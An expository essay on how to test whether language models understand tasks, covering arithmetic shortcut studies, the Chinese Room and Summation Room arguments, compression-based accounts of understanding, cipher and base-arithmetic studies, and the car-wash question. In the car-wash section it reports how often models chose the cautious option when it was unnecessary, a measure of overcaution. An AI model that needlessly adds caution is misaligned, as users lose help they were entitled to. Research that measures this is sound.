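The five models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and the small Llama-3.1-8B, could often use quick methods but seldom did so unprompted. On four-digit problems that had a quick method, they used it in 20–39% of answers when asked to work step by step, and in 68–86% when asked to rely on easy calculations and number sense. On eight-digit problems, the second prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 80% to 95%.

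The models were much worse at judging whether a quick method existed. When asked whether they could solve a problem significantly faster with mental maths or a clever observation, they answered yes for 83–100% of the problems that had a quick method, but correctly answered no for only 0–21% of the controls. GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time and was right 66% of the time, because about two-thirds of the problems had a quick method. No other model scored higher.

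There was no human group for this task, and at least one control, 47 × 40, is questionable. The researchers say the numbers in the controls were not supposed to be multiples of ten. Many people would do this problem in their heads by working out 47 × 4 and adding a zero, so a model that answered yes was arguably right.

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the models to invent a pair of problems, one with a quick method and one without. Only 2–24% of the pairs passed all six automatic checks, but the marking was again strict. GPT-4o-mini proposed estimating 4,800 × 2,100 as 5,000 × 2,000, which is easy and less than 1% out. The pair failed because this type of problem required rounding to powers of ten, such as 1,000 or 10,000.

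Even if the results hold up, they don't show a misunderstanding unique to models. Zhuang and colleagues compare them with research in which children become fluent in a procedure before they understand the idea behind it. A pupil who has just learnt a procedure may well use it on problems where it doesn't apply.

### What a failure shows

A wrong answer is not a reliable sign that a model lacks an ability. In one condition, *SenseMath* tested models with instructions to work digit by digit, without estimating. On four-digit problems that had a shortcut, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. With the number-sense prompt, it was 73%. The study limited every answer to 512 tokens (the short chunks in which a model reads and writes text), and the downloadable models often ran out of space before finishing. Someone who saw only the 26% might conclude that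 Qwen3-30B cannot do four-digit arithmetic.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", which means overlooking how some other factor can make a model fail at something it is able to do. They rely on linguists' distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how someone uses that ability on a particular occasion. A person who knows the rules of grammar can still garble a sentence when tired.

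*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such factors, including the wording of the prompt, the amount of text the model can take in, and the required answer format. Some tests check whether a model recognises that a person can believe something false, for example that her keys are still where she left them. A model with only pre-training may be unable to answer in the required format, but testers can compare the probabilities it gives to different endings of the test story. These may show that it predicts the person will look in the wrong place.

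A missing tool can have the same effect. The models in the game theory tasks had to produce a table of payoffs that met several numerical conditions, and a program that checked each attempt might have helped a great deal. GPT-4o's failed rhymes could be a similar case. It recognised afterwards that the lines did not rhyme, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge, but it had written them from start to finish with no chance to revise, whereas most people revise rhyming verse a good deal as they write.

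Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, dismissing a model's method because people use a different one. This bias is harder to avoid, since an unusual method is sometimes a real weakness. For instance, Gemini's rule of sorting objects by size failed on the next grid of its puzzle, which was a good reason to reject it. If a strange rule kept working on every new grid, its strangeness alone would be a poor reason to deny that the model had understood. Someone who thinks understanding requires a humanlike inner model would disagree.

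Testers can also hold models to a standard that people do not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this as "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging non-humans against an inflated picture of human ability. Testers who do this treat people's errors as slips but a model's errors as proof that it doesn't understand. Without human scores, the potemkin study cannot rule this out.

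A defender of the model could use these points to excuse any failure, since they can always suggest another obstacle. Testers have to remove the suggested obstacle, see whether the model succeeds, and check that they haven't given away the answer. In a game, for example, they can remove an obstacle by letting the model keep its notes between moves, but telling it the rules would do part of the task for it.

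### Controls from research on infants and animals

Psychologists who study babies and animals have long faced both problems, because they cannot assume that their subjects think like human adults. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that these psychologists spend years learning to design careful control experiments, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods.

The classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do sums by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans could no longer answer. He had been reacting to small movements that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

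Mitchell describes a neural network with a similar problem. It was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions with rulers. A control like Pfungst's would show the network the same lesions with and without rulers. The paired sentences in Winograd schemas work the same way.

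Research on infants is a better guide to avoiding false failures. Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers often measure how long they look at something, assuming that they look longer at what surprises them. To test whether babies can add, a researcher might show one group a doll being joined by another behind a screen, and show a second group two dolls with one being taken away. Both groups then see either one doll or two. If the first group looks longer at one doll and the second looks longer at two, a simple preference for more dolls cannot explain the result. Similarly, when a model cannot produce an answer in the right format, researchers can look at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

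A valid test for a language model would need controls of both kinds, and people would have to take it under the same conditions as the model. But controls rule out only the explanations a researcher has thought of, and the imaginary haiku machine makes mistakes where a teacher would never look. Testers would therefore also have to ask many questions that seem too easy to bother with, and use the model's mistakes to learn how it misunderstands things instead of assuming that it does so as people do. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) likewise questions the use of human benchmarks and proposes alternatives.

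Once psychologists have learnt how five-month-old babies go wrong, they can apply that knowledge to babies born years later. AI researchers lack this advantage because developers replace their models every few months and change how they train them, so a set of questions that works as a keystone for one model may not work for its successor. Researchers could measure how much models' misunderstandings have in common from one generation to the next, and the answer would determine whether anyone could write a reliable exam for a model that does not yet exist.

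## Tasks too large to be done from memory

Writing an exam for a future model is hard because nobody knows how that model will misunderstand things. Another argument avoids this problem by counting the different questions a task can contain. If there are too many for any machine to store the answers, a machine that answers reliably must be doing something other than recalling them. Computer scientists developed this argument in reply to two thought experiments, which philosophers had used to argue that right answers never guarantee understanding.

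### The Chinese Room and Aunt Bertha

John Searle published the first thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large book of instructions in English. People outside pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to produce replies as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand a word of the exchange, so Searle concluded that the right behaviour is not enough for understanding. A common objection, the "systems reply", is that the man and the book together understand Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and throw it away. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

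Searle said little about what was in the book. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine whose workings are completely clear, an example the computer scientist Stuart Shieber recounts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). It stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type at every point in a conversation of up to an hour. The replies are those that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine only finds its place among the stored conversations and prints the next line, so any intelligence in the replies is Aunt Bertha's. It would still pass any Turing test of up to an hour.

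The definition of a task that requires understanding covers only feasible systems, so this machine is a counterexample only if someone could build it. In that case, an hour's conversation would not require understanding.

### The Summation Room

Hector Levesque, who later proposed Winograd schemas, discussed Searle's book in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He pointed out that some books would teach the man Chinese, such as a large English–Chinese manual with instructions to translate each message, think of a reply and translate it back. Searle needs a book that produces good replies without teaching the man anything, and Levesque claimed that no such book exists. Since nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese would look like, he argued from a simpler case.

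In Levesque's Summation Room, a man who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must give the sum of each list. He looks up the answers in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty levels. He goes to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continues to the twentieth number, where he finds the sum and copies it out. He isn't adding, just as he wouldn't be if he phoned a friend for the answer, and this seems to prove Searle right.

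However, Book A cannot exist. Each of the 20 numbers in a list has 10¹⁰ possible values, so there are 10²⁰⁰ possible lists. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A more usual estimate for the observable universe is 10⁸⁰ atoms, which raises the figure to 10¹²⁰ sums per atom. A shorter book would not help. If it held 10²⁰ sums, roughly the most that Levesque thought anyone could store in 2009, the chance that it included a random list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

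Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has a table that gives a two-digit number for any two digits, and instructions for using it. To combine 7 with 095, the man looks up 7 and 5 and gets 12. He keeps the 2 and looks up the 1 with the 9, which gives 10. He keeps the 0 and looks up the 1 with the remaining 0, which gives 01, so the result is 102. By doing this for every digit in each column, from right to left, he can find the sum of the whole list. Levesque argues that a man who memorises Book B has learned to add.

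Whether the method extends to other lists matters more than the size of the table. A book with a table for pairs of two-digit numbers would still teach addition, in base 100 instead of base 10. If the lists grow from twenty numbers to twenty-one, Book A must become ten billion times as long, while a man with Book B only has to do a little more work. Levesque would count as addition any method that, without outside help, takes the numbers apart, works on the pieces, puts the results together and extends to any list. Likewise, a procedure discovered in 1962 is still multiplication, though it multiplies large numbers in far fewer steps than the school method.

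Levesque reached this conclusion about every feasible solver without examining any of them. He then applied it to Searle's case. If nobody can fake a twelve-digit reply to a single 200-digit message, why should an unlimited conversation in Chinese be easier to fake?

### How long a test needs to be

No tester can try all 10²⁰⁰ lists, so the argument also needs a way to get from a sample to the whole. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, it is unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, suppose a machine replies sensibly in 75% of k conversations drawn at random from all possible ones. If it could really handle only half of them, the chance of its doing so well would be less than:

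> e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber compares this to an interactive proof in computer science, in which someone asks random questions until the chance of being wrong is negligible.

He then works out how long each conversation must be to rule out a machine like Block's. He generously assumes that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so about 670 characters are enough for 10²⁰⁰ different messages. This is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about four minutes of speech would be enough.

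Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that the lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that it would still be finite, so a program that passes a test of fixed length exists at least in theory. Someone who thinks that no practical program could pass must therefore defend the much stronger claim that every program that passes needs exponentially more time, memory or code as the test gets longer. Book B shows that the equivalent claim is false for addition, and the long exchanges that people now have with language models are at least some evidence against the claim for conversation.

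The same reasoning works for real machines, which have far less memory than the universe. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters stores 16 bits, the model stores 2.8 trillion bits. A table of the sums of every pair of six-digit numbers would have a trillion entries of about 20 bits each, or half as many entries if it ignored the order of the two numbers. GPT-3 could not hold that table even if it stored nothing else. A model of this size that was nearly always right about random six-digit sums must therefore be working most of them out. A high score on four-digit sums would not be enough to show this, because that table needs fewer than two billion bits and would easily fit.

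### What the argument does not rule out

The argument works only if testers draw their questions from the whole range of possible inputs. This is easy for sums, since a program can generate random numbers, but most benchmarks are fixed collections. A phone could store the answers to all of GSM8K's school maths problems, no matter how many similar problems someone could write. Similarly, Shieber points out that if the questioner in a software demonstration sticks to topics the program handles well, the transcript looks impressive but proves nothing about other topics.

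Testers must also exclude outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that can take two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. Each judge would be conversing with an intelligent being, but that being would be the other judge.

A more serious problem is that a solver can work without stored answers and still lack a correct general method. For example, a program could add two ten-digit numbers by working out each digit of the answer from that column and the three columns to its right, assuming there is no carry if those columns don't show whether there is one. It would be wrong only when a carry has to pass through three consecutive columns in which the two digits add up to 9, which happens in about 0.3% of random pairs. On a test of 1,000 random sums it would get about 997 right, and most people would assume the other three were slips. But its answer to 4,445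 + 5,556 would be 1 instead of 10,001, and with thousand-digit numbers it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

This program needs very little memory and easily meets Shieber's standard, but it doesn't meet Levesque's because it gets worse as the numbers get longer. A system that scores high on a very large task therefore can't be using a table of answers, but it may be using a set of partial rules that covers most cases.

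On most views, even a perfect method is not enough for understanding, because a mechanical adding machine can carry out something like the method in Book B with gears. Levesque concedes that a man who has memorised Book B may never have heard of addition and need not connect what he is doing with counting, but maintains that the man still knows how to add.

That may be right, but it helps less with Searle's case. A man could follow a compact rulebook for Chinese without knowing that any of the characters meant "dog", and this is the kind of understanding Searle said was missing. Levesque chooses not to distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding what someone says and being intelligent, but his argument supports the first much better than the other two. Shieber is more cautious. He claims only to have answered Block's objection and allows that a different one might succeed.

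### Understanding as compression

A machine that cannot store a table has to use something shorter, and it can do that only if the answers follow some pattern. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses this idea to define understanding in a way that could apply to machines. On this account, a system understands a property of something, such as the position of a planet, if it meets four conditions:

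- it contains an adequate model of the thing
- the model tracks the property without memorising it
- fixed procedures connect the model to the thing, as a camera or keyboard might
- the system can use the model to derive predictions about the property

Freeborn explains memorising in terms of compression. A hypothesis H compresses a set of data D if:

> L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. A system that only memorises its data saves no bits.

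One of Freeborn's examples is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. Listing the answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers takes about 87,000 bits, but the rule that determines every answer can be stated in one sentence.

Freeborn trained a small neural network on a random 60% of the pairs. It soon got nearly all of them right but did badly on the remaining 40%. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. The training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler solutions, and earlier research suggests that without this penalty the network would have gone on memorising. A network can memorise a task this small, so the evidence that this one had found a rule comes from its accuracy on the unseen pairs, not from the size of the task.

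Compression alone isn't enough, because a short rule can be the wrong one. The network that judged skin lesions partly by the rulers in the photographs had also found a pattern in its training data. Freeborn therefore adds a test of whether predictions hold when irrelevant things change:

> p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)) for every change π in the set Π

Here p̂ is the prediction that system S makes about a situation ω. The set Π contains changes that should not affect the answer, such as altering the lighting in a photograph or removing a ruler. A system understands more if it compresses more and if its predictions hold under a wider range of changes.

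The faulty adding program would therefore understand addition to some degree. Freeborn thinks the same is often true of neural networks, whose understanding is real but "fractured", meaning that it consists of many rules that each work in a limited area. This may be one cause of the jagged profile. Freeborn cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", but mostly leaves language models for later work. Freeborn says researchers would first have to establish whether these models understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

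People who reject this account's definition of understanding can still say that a system has a method but doesn't understand. A pocket calculator seems to meet all the definition's conditions. It doesn't store the sums, its keys and display connect it to numbers in a fixed way, and it works for any numbers that fit. Anyone willing to say that a calculator understands sums can also say that the Summation Room requires understanding. Freeborn calls the definition deliberately thin and does not claim that it captures the ordinary meaning of "understanding".

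The definition is also hard to use for judging tasks in advance. A very large task forces a successful system to compress, but it forces the system to find a pattern that holds when irrelevant things change only if the test items include such changes. If every malignant lesion in a test came with a ruler and no benign one did, a system that looked only for rulers would get full marks, however many photographs there were. Freeborn accepts that the choice of changes depends on one's interests, so somebody still has to decide which ones a system must handle.

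### What "AI-complete" would have to mean

We could also learn something from the task alone by proving that any system that does it well must also have other abilities. The term "AI-complete", which researchers applied to translation, is based on this idea. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Erik Mueller, an early user of the term, wrote in a 1987 thesis that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others.

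NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. One problem reduces to another if a fast, mechanical procedure can turn any instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer.

For example, suppose you have a list of which guests at a party know each other, and you want to find ten who are all strangers to one another. Your program can only find groups in which everybody knows everybody else. If you swap "know" and "don't know" throughout the list and run the program, the ten people it finds will all be strangers. Swapping the words is trivial, so all the difficulty is in the search that the program performs.

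Some language tasks reduce to others in a similar way. To solve the Winograd schema about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, you can ask a translator to put the sentence into French. "Trophée" is masculine and "valise" is feminine, so the translator has to choose between "il" and "elle" for "it", and the choice shows which object is too large. A perfect translator could therefore solve any schema whose two nouns differ in gender in French.

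To prove that translation is AI-complete, someone would first have to define precisely the inputs and right answers for every other task, which nobody has done for, say, writing a good obituary. For each task, they would then need a procedure that turns any input into a text to translate and turns the translation back into an answer. The procedure would have to be simple, because a complex one might do the difficult part of the task itself, instead of leaving it to the translation.

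The translator would also have to be right about any strange sentences the procedure produced. In such a sentence, the gender of a pronoun could depend on the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, but a good translator does not need to get that sentence right. A reduction in the theory of NP has to work for every instance, whereas a benchmark score is an average over a sample. A system can therefore translate very well by the usual standards without being able to do the other tasks.

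Researchers have tried to make the idea more exact. Roman Yampolskiy has proposed calling a problem AI-complete if people can solve it and a fast program can convert any other AI problem into it. In 2007 Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir described an imaginary computer that can consult a person, and measured a task's difficulty by how much work the computer and the person must each do.

Even a full set of reductions would show only that a system able to do one task could do the others. Showing that they all require understanding would also take an independent proof for at least one of them. The theory of NP-completeness started from a direct proof of this kind. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that every problem in NP reduces to a certain problem in logic, and other researchers then showed that this problem reduces to many more. Nobody has a comparable proof that any task requires understanding, unless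 having a method for addition counts as understanding it.

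## Predicting failures from how a model was trained

Predicting which tasks a model will get wrong is less ambitious than proving that a task requires understanding, and one way to do it is to start from how the model was trained. Biologists reason similarly about birds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds in the ground each year and find them again months later, so we would expect them to remember places well. In tests of this ability, they do better than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

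McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected a model to do better when a task is common in such text, when the right answer is a probable string of words and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even for mechanical tasks like reversing a list of words, where the right answer doesn't depend on how probable the words are.

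### Common and rare ciphers

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu", and a shift of 13 turns it into "png". A person who can decode one of the 25 shifts can decode them all, because the method is the same. But some shifts are much more common in text than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and people who explain the cipher often start with 1.

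McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred ordinary sentences in each cipher, told it the shift and showed it an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift. Someone who picked three shifts at random would have had a 1 in 2,300 chance of naming the right three, so this result strongly supports the theory. The theory was less successful at predicting the order of the three, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from the text they searched.

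Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Applying a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 × x + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

Sorting numbers is a useful control. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, so the theory predicts little difference between them. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

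The argument about probable answers uses Bayes' rule:

> P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second should not matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose a model gives the right word a fit of 0.9 and a wrong word a fit of 0.1, but the wrong word is 20 times as common in that context. The wrong word then scores higher, 2 to 0.9.

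To test this, the researchers changed ordinary sentences into odd ones, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to make them odder still. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its mistakes often read more naturally than expected from faulty decoding. For example, with a shift of 2, it turned "if they don't come" into "if there isn't cake".

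The theory predicts only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, so success on all of them with a better prompt or a better model would not refute it. A model that made many mistakes on both the common and the rare version of a task, but did consistently better on the rare one, would be evidence against the theory.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with a preview of OpenAI's o1, which writes a chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% on the most probable sentences to 47% on the least probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It got 99.9% of the second-letter acronyms right, though it used far more tokens on them than on first-letter ones. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort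 words that all began with "i".

Training for reasoning therefore removed many of the failures that the theory predicted, but traces of the underlying pattern remained. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to look for such traces directly. In its experiment, a model is given coded text in which nothing favours one shift over another and has to say which shift produced it, so any regular preference must come from the model.

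### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to change the rules of a task it does well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function that turns an input x into an answer y under conditions w:

> f_w: X → Y

Most tests change only the input, but Wu and colleagues changed the conditions in 11 tasks while keeping the reasoning the same. A model should do about as well as before if its method is general, and worse if its method works only under the usual conditions.

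One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers in other bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 65, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, makes exactly one nine, so the answer is 103, rather than the 92 you would get if you forgot about the base.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
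|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Reasoning step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

A perfect score in base 10 does not show that a model has a general method, because there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and it could memorise all the sums. The low scores in base 9 suggest that GPT-4's method was at least partly tied to base 10. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it was right 90% of the time when the researchers asked which number comes next in base 9.

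GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9, and better in base 16, which needs six extra digits, than in base 11. Difficulty doesn't explain these differences, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and seldom use the other two. Difficulty may still account for part of the gap between base 10 and the rest. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to unfamiliar bases if they had enough time, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

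Worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 was not limited to reciting sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones, so ordinary scores still partly predict performance under changed rules.

Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports a test in which models answer questions from data tables, some with altered facts. GPT-5.4-Mini was just as accurate with the altered tables when it only had to look up one cell. It lost 10 points on questions that needed more steps and 19 on the hardest ones. Stronger models did better but were still less accurate with the altered tables. One possible reason is that models who know the real facts can get some answers about the original tables right even when their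 reasoning goes wrong.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

*BrainBench* (2026) attributes this kind of mistake to the models' training. In most text about short distances, walking is the sensible choice, and a model may follow that pattern even though it has the information that a car has to be at the car wash. Models averaged 40% on the benchmark's questions with a hidden physical condition like this one.

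The software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 chose driving the first time, but only five chose it ten times out of ten, and 33 never chose it in ten attempts. Two of Perplexity's models gave the right answer for a strange reason. They argued that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving.

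Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked at how the distance and the goal influence the choice. They took seven models that anyone can download and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and for a coffee shop. Their score is positive when a model prefers walking:

> s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Distance should affect whether to walk or drive for coffee, but not for a car wash, so s should stay below zero and hardly change in the car-wash case. Instead, in all seven models the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve and was lower by a roughly constant amount. The goal of washing the car shifted the models towards driving, but distance still affected their choice. Six of them preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

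The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away. When Wunderlich tested the same model, it chose driving only once in ten attempts, so its answer evidently depends on how the question is asked.

The researchers also replaced either the distance or the goal in the question to see which had more influence. When the new text contradicted the original, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal. When the new text was neutral, it had 1.2 to 19 times as much. Li and colleagues therefore treat this test as a rough indication and rely on the curves.

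A model can also choose driving because it always prefers the more cautious option. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, since a couch is too heavy to carry. They then tested ten models, in versions available in July 2026. These are the results for four of them:

| | Chose the cautious option when it was necessary | Chose it when it was unnecessary |
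|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The human figures are inflated because the researchers used the same people's ratings to decide which questions to keep. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked perfect on a test with only the first kind of question.

These results only partly support the explanation from training. If models followed whatever advice is usually right, they should have trouble with many kinds of hidden condition. They mostly did well, except when something had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. On those questions the ten models averaged 73% correct, compared with at least 92% on every other kind, and GPT-5.4 got 47%. So knowing that a pattern is common in text was not enough to predict which exceptions models would find hard.

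The car wash question is arguably ambiguous because it doesn't specify where the car is, but the models that recommended walking usually gave reasons such as saving fuel and did not mention another reading. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. One answer that Opper collected from a model did note that walking would make sense if someone else were bringing the car. When 10,000 people had to choose between the same two options, only 71.5% chose driving. Li and colleagues left out questions for which people accepted both answers, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the mistakes on their test.

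Later results are mixed. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll* of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* of 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes were for walking. In a single run that Opper published, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and explained that the car had to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 attempts with a prompt that made it reason in a fixed structure, but in only 0–30% of attempts when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt.

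The question is now famous, so a newer model's training data may include the answer. Less famous versions are a better test. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### A model whose training data are known

Companies seldom publish their models' training data, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate its contents from collections of web text. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small model from scratch. The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid.

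Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, solved them with an ordinary algorithm, and wrote each solution as a sentence made up of the starting board, the moves and a full stop. The model learned to predict the next symbol. On 3,000 new boards, it failed twice and played exactly the algorithm's moves 2,996 times. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised them.

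But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably did not include any. However, every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had completed the last move many times in training but had almost certainly never seen a sentence start with such a board. A solver that looked only at the current board would choose the same move regardless of how it got there.

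Anyone who knew how Bhatia chose the training boards could have known in advance that easy boards were out of distribution. That would have been a good reason to test them, but not proof that the model would fail. The 99.9% score did not reveal the weakness because the test boards were random too. The model is far smaller than a chatbot and had no other training to draw on, so the result shows how such a failure can happen but not how often it happens in larger systems.

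### Abilities that a computer can check

Models now train on problems whose answers a computer can check, as well as on predicting internet text. If a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer, training makes the steps in those two more probable. This is harder to do with obituaries, because no program can reliably tell which of eight is best.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Checks work best when they are objective, fast, easy to repeat and able to tell a better answer from a worse one. The same year, Andrej Karpathy argued in an essay on verifiability that AI automates what a computer can check, much as older software automates what a programmer can specify. On this view, models should improve fastest at tasks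 like mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers, and this uneven training should make their abilities uneven.

Evidence would count against this if models remained poor at an easy-to-check task despite developers training them hard on it, or if they improved as fast at a hard-to-check task as at easy-to-check ones.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the prediction. AI agents settled open mathematical questions with proofs that a computer could check, while Planned Obsolescence still described their writing as poor. Results improved quickly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which a computer scores automatically. Mollick's complaints about Fable 5.2 were about taste and excessive length, and no simple program checks for either.

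The change since 2020 is perhaps better evidence. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got most four-digit sums wrong, and mathematics is now among the models' greatest strengths. Developers changed how they train models over those six years, while people still find the same tasks difficult.

Other results fit less well, because models also fail some tasks that a computer can check. A program can draw any number of clocks and check the answers, yet models did badly on ClockBench. A simulator can check whether laundry is in a washing machine, but no model in the humanoid robot test put any in. A computer could also instantly check answers to the car-wash question.

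Outsiders can rarely check a defender's claim that developers have not trained models much on clocks or laundry. The claim may be true, but the same defence works for almost any failure. A task that is easy to check might also be hard to train because the model rarely succeeds at it. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes 64 of them, there is only a 6% chance that any are right, so training usually has no correct answer to reinforce. A forecaster would need to know how often the model already succeeds, as well as whether a computer can check the answers.

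The available evidence is also biased toward the prediction, because researchers can measure progress most easily on tasks that a computer can score. If models had become much better at comforting people or running meetings, few benchmarks would show it. By 2025 models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming, so Wei and Karpathy were partly explaining a trend that people could see.

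### How far training carries over

Ilya Sutskever's claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" implies that training on mathematics and programming improves their judgement elsewhere much less than one would hope. It therefore matters more which tasks a computer can check than it would if models learned as people do. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second. He suggested that developers choose training problems with benchmarks in mind. Together with poor generalisation, this would explain why models do so well on tests but still make such mistakes in ordinary use.

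People have an advantage in this comparison, since evolution has prepared them for seeing and moving, and adults have years of experience. Sutskever answers that people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and that both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This is somewhat persuasive, although evolution could have given people general abilities that help with both.

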